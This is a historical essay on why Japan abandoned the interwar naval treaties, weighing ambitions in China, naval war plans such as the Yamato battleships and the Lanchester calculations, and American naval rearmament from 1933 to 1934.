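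American officials also saw this connection. In a despatch of 27 December 1934, *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, Grew argued that Washington could expect Tokyo to listen to its protests over trade and treaty rights only if the naval ratio backed them. When the Japanese called their country the stabilising factor in East Asia, he wrote, they meant a "Pax Japonica", with complete commercial control of the region and, for some of them, political control as well. If the ratio helped the United States put pressure on Japan over China, Japan had a reason to get rid of it. Grew wrongly expected Japan to return with compromise proposals before the treaty expired.

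### Conquest and immunity

Freedom to expand can mean the ability to conquer territory overseas, which requires a fleet that can carry troops there and defeat the defenders, or immunity from outside interference in a land campaign, which requires only enough strength to deter other powers. Japan's army could reach Manchuria and northern China without a major naval campaign, so the realist argument about China is mainly about immunity.

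Yamamoto proposed abolishing the ships that an American fleet would need to cross the Pacific, which fits a government that wanted immunity from that fleet. In 1934 Hirota also suggested freezing every navy at its tonnage of 1 January 1937, then reducing each until it could only prevent attacks on its own coast (the telegram is in the State Department's files). A Japan planning to seize the Philippines or the Dutch East Indies would have had little use for such a navy. However, Hirota did not control the admirals, and the delegation never made his suggestion a demand.

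After Japan gave notice, Osumi told the journalist Gareth Jones (1935) that Japan, Britain and the United States faced one another "in the three important sections of the world" and should stand on an equal footing. This suggests he saw them as three regional powers, each dominant in its own waters.

Other governments could not easily tell whether Japan wanted a stronger fleet for defence or for expansion in China. A fleet that kept the Americans out would protect both Japan's coast and an army advancing into China, so even a defensive naval policy could threaten China. Grew believed that "certain elements" in the services and patriotic societies wanted far more than Manchuria. He listed China, the Philippines, Siam, the Dutch East Indies and Vladivostok among the places they hoped to take one step at a time. He did not say that the cabinet had adopted these aims.

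In August 1936 the cabinet, by then led by Hirota, did adopt something like a plan for expansion. Its Fundamentals of National Policy called for expansion both on the continent and to the south, and for a navy able to hold the western Pacific against the United States. This document fits well with Crowley's reading of Japanese policy as a deliberate programme. But it came twenty months after the notice of withdrawal and seven months after the walkout, when the navy was already free to plan without limits and needed a purpose that would justify its budget.

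Another problem with this explanation is that Japan already had a good deal of immunity from naval intervention. It had conquered Manchuria while bound by the ratio, and neither Britain nor the United States had sent a fleet. The treaty also limited the bases from which they might have done so. A realist can reasonably answer that Japan was thinking of the future, when American naval building might have changed the balance and the Japanese army might have gone further into China. But this answer moves the cause from what Japan had done in Manchuria to what its leaders expected to happen, and the evidence for those expectations is thinner.

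### The army wanted China and the navy wanted out

The army conquered Manchuria, while the navy pressed to end the treaty. If Japan gave notice to protect its expansion in China, the army should have been at least as eager as the navy to confront the United States, but in 1933 it was less eager.

That April the Army Ministry's military affairs section wrote an outline for talks with Washington. The section hoped that the United States would recognise Manchukuo, or at least accept Japan's policy there in practice. In return it was ready to suppress anti-American activity in China, make concessions over Japanese immigration, and negotiate on the naval question in good faith. The army, which had the most to lose in Manchuria, was therefore willing to bargain with naval limitation to keep it.

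In May the diplomat Ishii Kikujiro met President Roosevelt in Washington. Roosevelt told him that a proposed security treaty would not be used to interfere with Japan's past military actions in China and Manchuria, and that Japan could attach a reservation to make this clear. Inoue regards this as tacit acceptance of what Japan had done, but that is a generous reading because Roosevelt did not offer to recognise Manchukuo. Ishii also suggested an arbitration treaty, and Roosevelt liked the idea. On 31 May a truce halted the fighting in northern China. In June Grew reported that Japan's attitude towards the United States had improved markedly.

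These approaches led to no agreement. The State Department denied that it had agreed to any arbitration treaty, and when Ishii raised a trade treaty in London in July, Hull gave him no encouragement. The dates in the State Department's *Suggestions for Treaty of Arbitration and Reciprocal Commercial Treaty* show that American officials were still discussing the approaches in October. By then Hirota wanted to send a goodwill mission, and Grew and Hull discouraged that too.

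At the Five Ministers' Conference, the Foreign Ministry proposed the mission along with measures to avoid war with the United States, and the army accepted the plan without substantive changes. In its own paper, the army argued that China was a matter of principle for the Americans but of practical interest for Japan, and that Japan could therefore avoid a conflict by nominally respecting the open door, the principle of equal access to trade. The navy rewrote almost the whole proposal. It would support only diplomacy that left Japan's defences unrestricted and prepared for the naval conference, although it later gave way on the mission.

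Inoue concludes that an alliance of the army and the Foreign Ministry produced the policy of cooperation, and that the navy opposed both. His account makes it hard to believe that Japan had a single plan in which the army would expand on land while the navy removed the treaty that stood in the way. Money also divided the services. Grew reported that the Dutch minister in Tokyo thought the navy wanted to match the army's exploits to keep its standing with the public. If so, the navy had reasons to emphasise the American danger whether or not it cared about Manchuria.

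Realists can plausibly explain the overtures of 1933, because Japan wanted American cooperation only on condition that it kept Manchuria. Ishii intended to assure the Americans that Manchuria's door was open but to avoid promising equal opportunity, because he thought equal competition from other countries there would be a great nuisance to Japan. Nobody at the meetings that prepared his mission proposed giving up any control in Manchuria. The overtures show that Japan hoped to have both Manchuria and good relations with the United States. Kawajiri's argument is about which one Japan would give up if it could not have both, and Inoue's evidence supports him on that point.

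The reply works less well for the division between the army and navy. Realists can rightly say that a larger fleet would have protected the army's gains whatever the admirals' reasons for wanting one, but that is an effect of the policy. To show that expansion in China was the motive, they need evidence that the people who pressed for the notice did so to protect those gains, and there is little beyond Ishikawa's memorandum and Nomura's speech.

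### What the theory predicts

The date of the notice is weak evidence of Japan's motive, because December 1934 was the first useful date for giving it, whatever the motive. The changes in Japan's demands are better evidence. If the conquest of Manchuria had made the ratio system intolerable, Japan should have rejected the system soon afterwards. But in December 1932, fifteen months after the invasion began, it was still proposing ratios at Geneva, though higher ones. According to press reports in October 1933, it was still expected to ask for a larger ratio in cruisers and submarines. The demand for equality became settled policy only in 1934, so something besides the conquest must have hardened Japan's position in between. American naval building and the removal of moderate officers both took place in that period.

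An offer of a better ratio would have tested Japan's aims more directly. The 11:8 battleship ratio that Japan proposed at Geneva would have allowed it about 382,000 tons against an American total of 525,000. That is 73 percent, enough to meet the navy's 70 percent standard even if the United States brought every battleship to the Pacific. If the Americans left a third of their tonnage in the Atlantic, Japan would have had 9 percent more than the force facing it. A government that wanted only immunity should have accepted such terms in 1934, provided the non-fortification clause remained in force. Instead, Japan rejected ratios of any kind before the talks began.

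This counts against the modest version of the realist argument. Its defenders can say that Japan's aims had grown by 1934 and required a wider margin, or that Japan no longer trusted any agreement the United States might use against it over China. Either is possible, but Britain and the United States never offered Japan 73 percent, so nobody can be sure that Japan would have refused it.

In November 1934 Britain offered Japan equality of status, with fleets in much the same proportions as before. Japan's refusal gives the realists some support, because the offer would have met a complaint about prestige while leaving Japan no stronger at sea. According to the historian Kotani Ken, whose account Miura follows, Britain also proposed a non-aggression pact. This would have reduced the risk of British interference in East Asia, but the proposal brought no concession from Japan's navy. If Japan's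 government was concerned above all with China, it seems strange to have passed over the pact, though a British promise could not have restrained the Americans.

The theory explains the walkout of January 1936 less well. Japan's army had resumed its pressure on northern China during 1935, so the timing fits, and a government expecting trouble there might have wanted to avoid any new commitment. But the treaty the others signed in March would still have let Japan build as large a fleet as it could afford, so a desire for freedom in China does not by itself explain why Japan refused to negotiate on ship sizes and the exchange of information.

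## The case from naval war plans: larger battleships and overloaded ships

Japan's naval planners expected to fight a larger American fleet, and they wanted ships that the treaties did not allow. This is the second explanation for Japan's departure, and unlike ambitions in China, it may explain why Japan refused in 1936 even to discuss limits on the size of individual ships.

### One decisive battle

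In May 1905, the Japanese navy destroyed a Russian fleet that had sailed from the Baltic to Tsushima. The victory convinced Japanese officers that one great battle between big-gun ships would decide a naval war, according to Tsukamoto's *Japan's "Carrier Revolution" in the Interwar Period* (2016), which draws on *Kaigun* (1997), Evans and Peattie's detailed history of the Japanese navy. From 1907 the navy planned to wait for an American fleet in Japanese waters and destroy it in the same way.

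The Washington treaty left Japan with too few battleships to rely on this plan alone, so the navy added an earlier stage. Submarines would find the American fleet, follow it and attack it on the way. Cruisers and destroyers would then attack with torpedoes at night, before the battleships fought. Between 1926 and 1931 Japan built twenty-four large destroyers of the Fubuki class for this purpose. By 1933 it also had an oxygen-fuelled torpedo with a top speed of 48 knots and a maximum range of 40 kilometres.

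This plan helps explain why many officers resented the 1930 treaty even though it came close to meeting their demand for 70 percent in auxiliaries. The treaty limited the ships that were supposed to make up for the shortage of battleships. In 1931 Vice Admiral Matsuyama Shigeru, the head of naval aviation, proposed land-based heavy bombers, which no treaty limited.

Zimm's *American Calculations of Battleline Strength, 1941-2* describes a serious weakness in the plan. In repeated war games, Japanese officers never found the American fleet and predicted its route soon enough to concentrate their submarines and light forces against it. The plan also required the Americans to come straight across the Pacific, but from 1934 the US Navy planned to advance in steps, building bases as it went.

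### Where 70 percent came from

The official Japanese war history, as Tsukamoto reports it, traces the 70 percent standard to Akiyama Saneyuki and Sato Tetsutaro, two Naval Staff College instructors who studied past naval battles. Sato concluded that an attacking fleet had to be more than 50 percent larger than the defending fleet to win. If Japan had 70 percent of American strength, the American fleet would be 43 percent larger than Japan's, just short of Sato's threshold. If Japan had only 60 percent, the American fleet would be 67 percent larger and, by Sato's rule, should win.

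A formula published by the British engineer Frederick Lanchester in 1914 shows why a difference of ten points could seem so important. Lanchester's equations, as Fain (1977), in *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare*, summarises them, make each side's losses depend on the size of its opponent. Suppose that A American ships fight J Japanese ships, and that every ship puts enemy ships out of action at the same rate, k. Then:

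- American ships are lost at the rate kJ.
- Japanese ships are lost at the rate kA.

During the battle, A² and J² both fall at the rate 2kAJ, so the difference between them stays the same. A fleet's fighting power is therefore proportional to the square of its numbers. If the American fleet counts as 1, a Japanese fleet of 0.6 has a fighting power of 0.36, and one of 0.7 has 0.49. Adding one-sixth more ships raises fighting power by more than a third.

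| Japanese fleet, if the American fleet is 100 | Japanese fighting power | American ships left after destroying the Japanese fleet | American losses before the battle that would make it even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.36 | 80 | 40% |
| 70 | 0.49 | 71 | 30% |
| 80 | 0.64 | 60 | 20% |

The square law assumes that all the ships on both sides fight from beginning to end, with no retreats or reinforcements. It also assumes that the ships are equally good, that any ship can fire at any other, that hits come at a steady rate, and that gunners switch to a new target as soon as theirs sinks. In a worked example of a battleship action on NavWeaps, the stronger fleet loses one ship and sinks all of its opponents. A real battle could go differently in darkness or smoke, or if part of one fleet arrived late. If each ship could engage only one opponent at a time, fighting power would be proportional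 to numbers, and the two Japanese fleets would be worth 0.6 and 0.7.

The law does not make 70 percent a threshold. Japan would still lose a straightforward battle at that ratio, so the standard made sense only if the Americans arrived weakened, as American planners assumed they would. Zimm reports their rule of thumb that a fleet lost 10 percent of its effectiveness for every 1,000 nautical miles from its main base, or about 30 percent by the time it reached the western Pacific. An American fleet of ten would then fight as a fleet of seven. It would meet an equal Japanese fleet under a 10:7 ratio and a slightly smaller one under 10:6.

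The two navies had reached similar conclusions through different reasoning, which made the ratio very hard to adjust. At 70 percent, Japan thought it had a fair chance of defending itself, but the Americans thought they could no longer protect the Philippines, so no figure would have satisfied both sets of planners.

These calculations explain the demand for 70 percent better than the demand for equality in 1934. Zimm suggests that the failure of the war games made the existing ratio look more dangerous and led to calls for Japan to leave the treaties. An admiral who no longer expected to weaken the Americans on their way would need an equal fleet. But the navy did not recalculate its needs very carefully. Bailey, in a study of military strategy, points out that the planned site of the battle kept moving further east while the force ratios hardly changed. Those ratios had been set for a battle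 close to Japan, where American ships would have to travel further.

### Fewer ships, but better ones

If Japan could not have more ships, it could try to make each one stronger. The US Naval War College rated a warship by multiplying its hitting power by its "life", the number of hits it could take. Under Lanchester's law, a fleet's strength is then this rating times the square of the number of ships. A fleet of 60 could therefore equal a fleet of 100 if its ships rated 2.8 times as high, for example by hitting two-thirds harder and surviving two-thirds more damage. A fleet of 70 would need ships rated about twice as high.

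Japan also had a financial reason to prefer quality to numbers. The Navy Ministry had estimated that the fleet Japan planned before the Washington conference would cost about 600 million yen a year to maintain, when the whole national budget for 1920 was 1,360 million. Ending the treaties would allow Japan to build as many ships as the United States, but Japan would still have to pay for them.

The treaties restricted this remedy too, because they limited both navies' battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. To gain a large advantage in individual ships, Japan had to escape these limits as well as the ratio.

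### The Yamato class

Ishikawa, the fleet-faction officer, argued in his memorandum of October 1933 that once Japan was free of the treaties, it could build a few giant battleships that would cancel the American lead in numbers. Fujimoto Kikuo, the head of the navy's design section, had a similar plan.

The plan for larger battleships relied on the size limits of the Panama Canal. American battleships had to be able to move between the Atlantic and the Pacific, and the canal's locks limited them to about 33 metres wide and 300 metres long. Warship Projects' *Yamato class genesis* (2018) says Japanese designers drew five versions of the largest battleship that would fit, all with 16-inch guns. Trench Art's *Japan's Super Battleships Were Awesome* puts the navy's estimate of the largest possible American ship at about 60,000 tons. Heavier guns need wider turrets and a broader hull. Japan did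 not have to send its ships through the canal, so it could choose 46 cm (about 18-inch) guns and armour thick enough to resist shells of the same size at the expected battle ranges.

Fujimoto did not expect the advantage to last. He thought the Americans would adopt 18-inch guns by 1941, and he wanted turret mountings wide enough to take 51 cm guns later. The canal was also a weaker limit on American battleships than it seemed. In 1940 Congress authorised the Montana class, which was too wide for the existing locks, although the United States never completed any of the ships.

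The design and the diplomacy advanced together:

| Date | Battleship design | Treaty policy |
|---|---|---|
| September 1929 | Hiraga Yuzuru, Fujimoto's predecessor and rival, sketches a battleship of about 62,000 tons | |
| April 1930 | | Japan signs the London treaty |
| April 1934 | Work begins on 46 cm and 51 cm guns | |
| July 1934 | Ezaki Iwakichi, Fujimoto's assistant, sketches ships of 50,000 and 67,000 tons | |
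| 7 September 1934 | | The policy of ending the Washington treaty goes to the emperor |
| October 1934 | The Naval General Staff formally requests a new battleship | Yamamoto opens talks in London |
| 29 December 1934 | | Japan gives notice |
| March 1935 | The first official design comes to 69,500 tons | |
| October 1935 | The navy settles the main features | |
| 15 January 1936 | | Japan walks out |
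| March 1937 | Designers finish the final plans | |
| 4 November 1937 | Work on the hull of Yamato begins | |

In October 1934 the staff asked for a battleship with at least eight 46 cm guns, a speed of 30 knots and a range of 8,000 nautical miles at 18 knots. Navypedia counts twenty-four designs from 1934 and 1935, displacing between 49,000 and 68,000 tons. The navy chose one with nine 46 cm guns and a speed of 27 knots. As completed, Yamato had a standard displacement of about 64,000 tons, over 80 percent more than the Washington limit.

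### Did the battleship plan cause the notice?

Work on the guns began five months before the policy of ending the treaty reached the emperor, so the navy was not simply responding to others' decision. But preparing a design does not commit a government to building it. Hiraga sketched a 62,000-ton battleship in 1929, yet Japan signed and ratified the London treaty the following year. Other navies drew such ships too. *Naval Monster*, a May 1936 press report from London, stated that the admiralties of the main powers had plans for ships of up to 57,000 tons.

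The formal request came after the decision to end the treaty but before Japan gave notice, so it looks more like a consequence of the decision than its cause. The navy's wish to overcome American numbers probably motivated both the decision and the request. Japan still had to give notice to build the ships legally, because it could not lawfully have begun a battleship of over 35,000 tons while the Washington treaty remained in force.

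In the same month as the staff's request, Yamamoto proposed in London that the powers abolish battleships. The proposal may have been sincere. Japan would have had much less need for Yamato if the United States had given up its battleships, but the United States seemed likely to refuse, and Japan would want to be ready if it did.

The surviving evidence does not allow much certainty about who intended what. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Yamato* (2023), Japan destroyed many of the design papers at the end of the war, and postwar accounts relied heavily on an article one of the designers published in 1953. The Warship Projects chronology uses Hiraga's surviving papers, but it comes from a specialist hobby site and gives the wrong month for the 1935 typhoon.

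The battleship plan explains the walkout better than it explains the notice. By January 1936 the navy had settled the main features of a ship that exceeded every limit on size and guns under discussion in London. A new treaty would also have required Japan to announce the ship's details in advance, but the plan depended on surprise. The navy forbade its designers to write down the gun's true calibre, so the designers called it a 41 cm gun. According to NavWeaps, its official name was the Type 94 40 cm gun.

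Japan itself gave a version of this reason in a 1936 statement, which American diplomats telegraphed from Tokyo and which is now in the US State Department's files. It argued that publishing its building plans would damage its security and drag it into a naval competition. The same telegram reported that foreign naval attachés expected Japan to build at least one battleship of up to 50,000 tons. According to the United Press Association's *World's Biggest Warship for Japan*, British officials had thought in February that Japan could not afford a huge building programme. The size of the guns stayed secret much longer. Zimm notes that in 1942 Allied intelligence still believed that Yamato was a 45,000-ton ship with 16-inch guns.

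This evidence gives the navy a strong reason to reject even a treaty without a ratio, but it does not prove that Nagano left London to protect the design. War plans also cannot explain why the rest of the government went along. Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, treats the navy's strategic requirements as the source of its 1934 demands and asks why the cabinet accepted such a risky policy.

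### The Tomozuru capsizing

The navy also sought more powerful small ships, with fatal results. The 1930 treaty exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less from its tonnage limits. In 1931 the navy dropped a planned class of 1,000-ton destroyers that would have counted against its total and ordered the exempt Chidori class of torpedo boats instead. The staff asked for a speed of 30 knots, three 12.7 cm guns and four torpedo tubes, nearly the armament of a destroyer. According to Navypedia, weapons made up 22.7 percent of the displacement.

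A leaning ship rights itself because the water pushes up more strongly on its lower side, and weight carried high in the hull weakens this effect. When builders weighed Chidori, the first of the class, after its launch in April 1933, they found it 30 tons too heavy, with its centre of gravity 30 centimetres higher than planned. On trials that autumn it rolled more than 30 degrees in a moderate turn, and the crew stopped the test. The builders added bulges to the sides, Chidori passed a second test, and the navy accepted it in November.

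Tomozuru, the third boat, entered service on 24 February 1934 with the same changes. It capsized in rough weather in the early hours of 12 March while returning to Sasebo from a training exercise. A hundred men died and sixteen survived. The Failure Knowledge Database's *Capsize of torpedo boat Tomozuru*, an engineering case study, explains that the boat carried a full load of weapons but little of the fuel and water that would have lowered its centre of gravity. Waves from behind also struck it at close to its natural rolling frequency.

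An inquiry led by Admiral Nomura reported on 2 April that the boat lacked stability. The navy drew up a separate remodelling plan for each of its vessels, and the shipyards carried out the work in 1934 and 1935. Fujimoto lost his post, although Warship Projects says the investigations found the staff as much to blame as the designers, because it had demanded too many weapons for the size of the hulls.

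### The Fourth Fleet Incident

On 26 September 1935 the Fourth Fleet ran into a typhoon during manoeuvres about 250 miles east of northern Honshu. Waves tore the bows off two Fubuki-class destroyers, Hatsuyuki and Yugiri. They also crushed the bridge of the destroyer Mutsuki, damaged the aircraft carriers Ryujo and Hosho, and loosened rivets in the heavy cruiser Myoko. The Auckland Star's *Fierce Typhoon* (1935) reported one sailor killed and 54 swept overboard and believed drowned. It gave the cause as a collision between four destroyers and an aircraft carrier; the navy kept the real cause secret.

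According to Kobayashi's *The 4th Fleet incident*, investigators found that the waves that day were only about ten times as long as they were high, while shipbuilders normally calculated a hull's strength for waves twenty times as long as they were high. The steeper waves raised the stress on a Fubuki-class hull by 45 percent amidships and 69 percent near the bow. The designers had saved weight by using thin steel towards the ends, and later additions had made the ships heavier. As the ships pitched, the deck plates buckled, cracked, and then gave way.

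In July, before the accident, an officer had found wrinkles in the deck of Murakumo, another ship of the class, and concluded that the hull was seriously weak. He wanted the navy to reconsider sending these destroyers on the manoeuvres, but his superior refused because he feared embarrassment and had only Murakumo strengthened. After the accident, shipyards stripped the decks and plating from most of the smaller ships and reinforced them. They also went back to rivets instead of welding at points critical to hull strength. They finished most of this work by the end of 1936 and the rest in 1938.

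### Treaty limits or excessive demands?

The second accident came nine months after Japan gave notice, so it cannot have caused the decision. The first came early enough to have influenced it. The navy learned from that accident that it could not keep adding weapons to small hulls, which may have made a larger total tonnage more attractive. But naval leaders were already demanding equality or a much larger share in 1933, before either accident. Giving notice also would not free the navy from the limits quickly, since they stayed in force until the end of 1936.

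Zimm makes the stronger claim that Japan probably had to leave the treaty because its new ships were so far over their permitted weight. The Nachi-class heavy cruisers exceeded their 10,000-ton limit by at least 1,000 tons and more likely by 3,000. Zimm puts the carriers Soryu and Hiryu above 18,000 tons, although Japan listed them at 10,500. The dates do not support this argument very well. Japan stayed in the treaty for years after Nachi entered service in 1928, and the two carriers were part of the 1934 building programme, so neither was afloat when Japan gave notice.

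The treaties were partly responsible for the Tomozuru accident, because without the 600-ton exemption the navy would probably have built a larger ship to carry the same weapons. They were less responsible for the broken destroyers. Japan designed the Fubuki class before any treaty limited destroyer tonnage. Kobayashi blames the Washington treaty's limits on total tonnage, but these covered only capital ships and aircraft carriers. Those limits mattered indirectly, because they led the navy to expect so much of its destroyers.

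Other navies had to follow the same rules for individual ships, and British and American experts had believed for years that Japan was putting too many weapons on its hulls, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Unfit for the Sea?* (1938). But American ships were vulnerable too, and three US destroyers capsized in a Pacific typhoon in December 1944 with their fuel tanks nearly empty. Two belonged to a class designed under the treaties, and the third was a larger wartime ship that no treaty had limited.

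The plans for Yamato also suggest that the main problem was the staff's demands. Designers tried to meet the requirements of October 1934 without any treaty limit, and their design was 294 metres long and 41 metres wide, too big for any of the navy's existing facilities. They had to cut its speed by about four knots to make it practical.

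## The case that American rearmament alarmed Japan

For three years after the London treaty of 1930, the United States built far fewer ships than it was entitled to. According to Andrade's *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, the navy began little more than a token replacement of its old vessels. Franklin Roosevelt reversed this policy when he became president in March 1933. His shipbuilding was lawful, and he presented it mainly as a way to create jobs, but many in Tokyo took it as preparation for war.

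In the third explanation, Japan and the United States were in a security dilemma. Each could feel threatened even if the other planned no attack, because it could count the other's ships but only guess at its intentions. Treaty limits are supposed to ease this problem by capping what each side can build. The 1930 limits did not do so in practice, because Japan had built up to its limit while the United States still had room to build.

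### Warships as public works

On 7 March 1933 the new navy secretary, Claude Swanson, told reporters that the administration would build the navy up to the treaty limits. The money came from the National Industrial Recovery Act of 16 June, which opens by declaring an emergency of "widespread unemployment and disorganization of industry" (U.S. Congress, *An Act to encourage national industrial recovery*, 1933). Roosevelt allotted $238 million of the act's funds to build 32 ships over three years. Five more ships in the navy's ordinary budget brought the total to 37, and the navy awarded the contracts on 3 August, according to a trade journal held by Maritime History of the Great Lakes.

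Warships suited a jobs programme because most of their cost was labour, about 85 percent according to the historian William McBride, quoted by da Cruz (2018). But Hall finds that Roosevelt also wanted to resist aggression abroad and knew that a larger fleet would help him in the next naval negotiations.

Swanson, the navy secretary, was open about the programme's military purpose, so Japanese officers did not have to invent one. He said the navy should be second to none and strong enough to protect every American possession overseas, which included the Philippines. In his annual report that December, he argued that American weakness had endangered peace because "undue weakness invited aggressive war", according to Star (Christchurch)'s *Naval Strength* (1933). He called the 32 ships a first step and recommended another 101.

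### The Vinson-Trammell Act

Congress took up Swanson's recommendation in January 1934, and Roosevelt signed the Vinson-Trammell Act on 27 March. The act, *An Act to establish the composition of the United States Navy* (U.S. Congress, 1934), set the navy's size at the treaty limits. It authorised a 15,000-ton aircraft carrier, 99,200 tons of destroyers and 35,530 tons of submarines, all to replace older vessels. Hall counts a total of 102 ships and 1,184 aircraft over a period ending in 1942. A press report from Washington in the Star (Christchurch, 1934) put the cost at $500 million to $750 million.

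The act authorised ships but provided no money, so the navy had to ask later Congresses for funds, which they could refuse. Roosevelt (1934), in *Statement Regarding the Signing of the Vinson Navy Bill*, stressed that the act was "not a law for the construction of a single additional United States warship". He hoped the conference of 1935 would agree on further reductions. Section 4 let him suspend construction to comply with a new treaty, except for ships already under way when the act passed. Japan could therefore still have stopped most of these ships by negotiating.

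Roosevelt described the law accurately, but construction soon followed. According to Columbia University's *The New Deal Yard, 1933*, public-works money paid for an immediate start on fourteen destroyers and six submarines. Japanese planners had good reason to assume that Congress would eventually fund the rest.

### Why only the United States could grow

According to Hall's figures, at the end of 1933 Japan was about 600 tons below its limit under the London treaty, and the United States was 157,280 tons below its own. For destroyers of 1,500 tons each, the American margin was enough for just over a hundred, while Japan's was enough for less than half of one.

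Hall does not divide these figures by class. If they refer to the auxiliaries limited in 1930, the balance was as follows.

| Auxiliary tonnage, end of 1933 | United States | Japan | Japan as share of United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty limit | 526,200 | 367,050 | 69.75% |
| Still unbuilt | 157,280 | 600 | |
| Counted against the limit | 368,920 | 366,450 | 99.3% |

Japan had almost as much auxiliary tonnage as the United States, even though the treaty allowed it just under 70 percent of the American limit. If both navies built to their treaty limits, Japan's ratio to American tonnage would fall by nearly 30 percentage points. With aircraft carriers included, it would fall from about 89 percent to 68 percent.

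This near-equality did not extend to battleships, of which Japan still had only nine to America's fifteen. It also left out many old American destroyers. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Genesis Modern Navy* (1966) explains that navies measured their treaty strength in ships that were not yet over-age, and that smaller surface ships became over-age at sixteen years. Many American destroyers dated from the First World War and were reaching that age. An American could therefore describe most of the Vinson-Trammell ships as overdue replacements, but to a Japanese officer a new destroyer was still a much more dangerous opponent than one built in 1918.

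Japan had accepted the lower ratio in 1930, so the United States could argue that it was only taking away an advantage that American neglect had given Japan. But Japan's navy had to plan against the American ships that actually existed, and their number was about to rise sharply.

Once Japan's navy reached the treaty limit, it could not respond by adding to its total in the restricted classes. It could still replace old ships, build types that the treaty did not restrict, or buy aircraft.

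### Who moved first

The dates complicate any claim that Japan was only reacting.

| Date | Move |
|---|---|
| November 1930 | Japan's cabinet approves the first supplement programme, of 39 ships |
| 1931 | Japan begins two 8,500-ton cruisers with fifteen 6-inch guns each |
| December 1932 | Japan proposes new limits at Geneva |
| 7 March 1933 | Swanson announces that the United States will build to the treaty limits |
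| 16 June 1933 | The National Industrial Recovery Act provides money for 32 American ships |
| 2 September 1933 | Tokyo announces that the American programme has led it to speed up its own building |
| 22 September 1933 | The United States refuses a British request to delay its new cruisers |
| 14 November 1933 | Britain announces larger cruisers |
| December 1933 | Japan announces a programme of 22 ships; Swanson recommends 101 more |
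| 27 March 1934 | Roosevelt signs the Vinson-Trammell Act |
| 7 September 1934 | Japan's policy of ending the Washington treaty goes to the emperor |

Japan's first supplement programme began more than two years before Roosevelt took office, when the United States was building very little. It was meant to fill the tonnage the London treaty allowed, and it included four large cruisers of the Mogami class. These ships had 6-inch guns and counted as light cruisers, but they were much bigger than most other light cruisers of the time.

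The American programme of 1933 included four 10,000-ton cruisers with the same number of 6-inch guns. The treaty had capped the American total of cruisers with 8-inch guns, so the navy fitted smaller guns to these large ships, according to a press report in Papers Past's *Naval Dispute*. The British Admiralty's director of plans warned in September that the ships would outclass Japan's, that Japan would have to respond, and that Britain would then have to follow.

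On 14 September Britain asked whether the United States would postpone the cruisers during talks among the three powers if Japan did the same. Hull told the British chargé that day that his government had no intention of entering an arms race. Eight days later the United States refused to change what it called a delayed programme, according to the Office of the Historian's summaries. By refusing, it missed a chance to learn whether Japan would accept mutual restraint. The governments also saw the same ships differently, since the Americans believed they were catching up.

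Britain did follow with larger cruisers. Sir Bolton Eyres-Monsell, the First Lord of the Admiralty, told Parliament that Britain would build two cruisers of about 9,000 tons and one small one instead of the four smaller cruisers it had planned. He said that both Japan and the United States were "fully entitled" to their large cruisers (Hansard, *HC Deb 14 November 1933 vol 281 cc737-8* (1933)). All three navies had stayed within the treaty while giving one another reasons to build bigger ships.

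### Japan's second programme

On 17 June 1933, the day after the American recovery act became law, a report from Tokyo described a three-year Japanese plan costing 440 million yen. The report, Otago Daily Times' *Naval Building* (1933), presented the plan as a response to the American programme and said the Japanese saw American aircraft carriers as a special menace. The Japanese navy could hardly have drawn up such a plan in a day. It may have started when Swanson announced his policy in March, or it may already have wanted the ships and used the American programme to justify them.

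By July the naval staff had a detailed list of ships, including two 8,500-ton cruisers, two aircraft carriers, fourteen destroyers and six submarines. The Taranaki Daily News' *Japanese Navy Building* (1933) reported that naval officials promised to fight any cut in their estimates. The Poverty Bay Herald's *Naval Programme* (1933) reported that in August a navy spokesman called Japanese building a protective measure prompted by other countries' large programmes, and dismissed talk of a naval competition leading to war with America as "mischievous propaganda". He was defending a budget as well as a policy, so his statement is only modest evidence of real alarm.

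The second supplement programme, which the government took up in 1934, provided for 48 ships and eight air groups. Twenty-two of the ships were cruisers, carriers, destroyers and submarines, which matches the number announced in December 1933. The other 26 were mostly types that the London treaty did not count, including sixteen torpedo boats and three seaplane tenders. The navy later converted the programme's two oilers into aircraft carriers. These choices fit the security dilemma well, because the navy had reached its treaty limit while its rival still had room to build, and it put much of its effort into ships the limit did not cover.

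### Did American building cause the demand for parity?

Japan had asked for near-parity in auxiliaries before Roosevelt began building warships. Its proposals at Geneva in December 1932 included higher ratios in battleships and heavy cruisers. According to Hall's summary, they also gave the three leading navies equal limits in three other classes: 150,000 tons of light cruisers, 150,000 of destroyers and 75,000 of submarines. With 80,000 tons of heavy cruisers, Japan would have had 455,000 tons of auxiliaries to America's 471,000, or about 97 percent. That was close to the ratio it actually held a year later, so the proposal would have made a temporary advantage permanent.

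Japan's position hardened while the American programme was getting under way. In September 1933 the Daily Express still described Japan's demand as a 10:10:7 ratio, according to *Pacific Supremacy* in Papers Past. Another report that month, also in Papers Past, said the American programme had led Japan to set up a naval commission to prepare a claim for parity. By the end of the year, a senior admiral had told the American naval attaché that Japan would demand parity in 1935 and that, if the others refused, "we shall return home".

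The timing is consistent with American influence, but in the same months opponents of the treaty were taking over the Japanese navy. Their arguments for parity often had little to do with American shipbuilding. Kato Kanji wrote that equality of armaments was "the prerogative of every independent nation", a claim that would have applied however few ships the United States built. Papers Past's *Is Naval Treaty Renunciation Planned?* reports that Araki, the army minister, objected in August that the ratio injured national prestige.

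The Vinson-Trammell Act came too late to start the demand. On 31 January 1934, while the bill was still before Congress, even the foreign minister, Hirota, told Japan's parliament that he doubted whether limiting navies by ratio was rational, according to Grew. The act could still have made it easier for Japan's leaders to agree that September to end the treaty, because it committed the United States to closing the gap.

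The common upper limit is better evidence that alarm mattered. If the powers had set a common ceiling for auxiliaries at Japan's existing limit of 367,050 tons, the United States, with about 368,920 tons, could have kept almost all its ships but would have lost the right to build more. Hirota told the American embassy in September 1934 that Japan had "no intention whatever" of building a navy equal to the British or American one. If he meant it, the practical value of a common limit was to hold down the American fleet. But the Japanese navy was then preparing to order giant battleships, so Hirota's assurance is a poor guide to what the admirals wanted.

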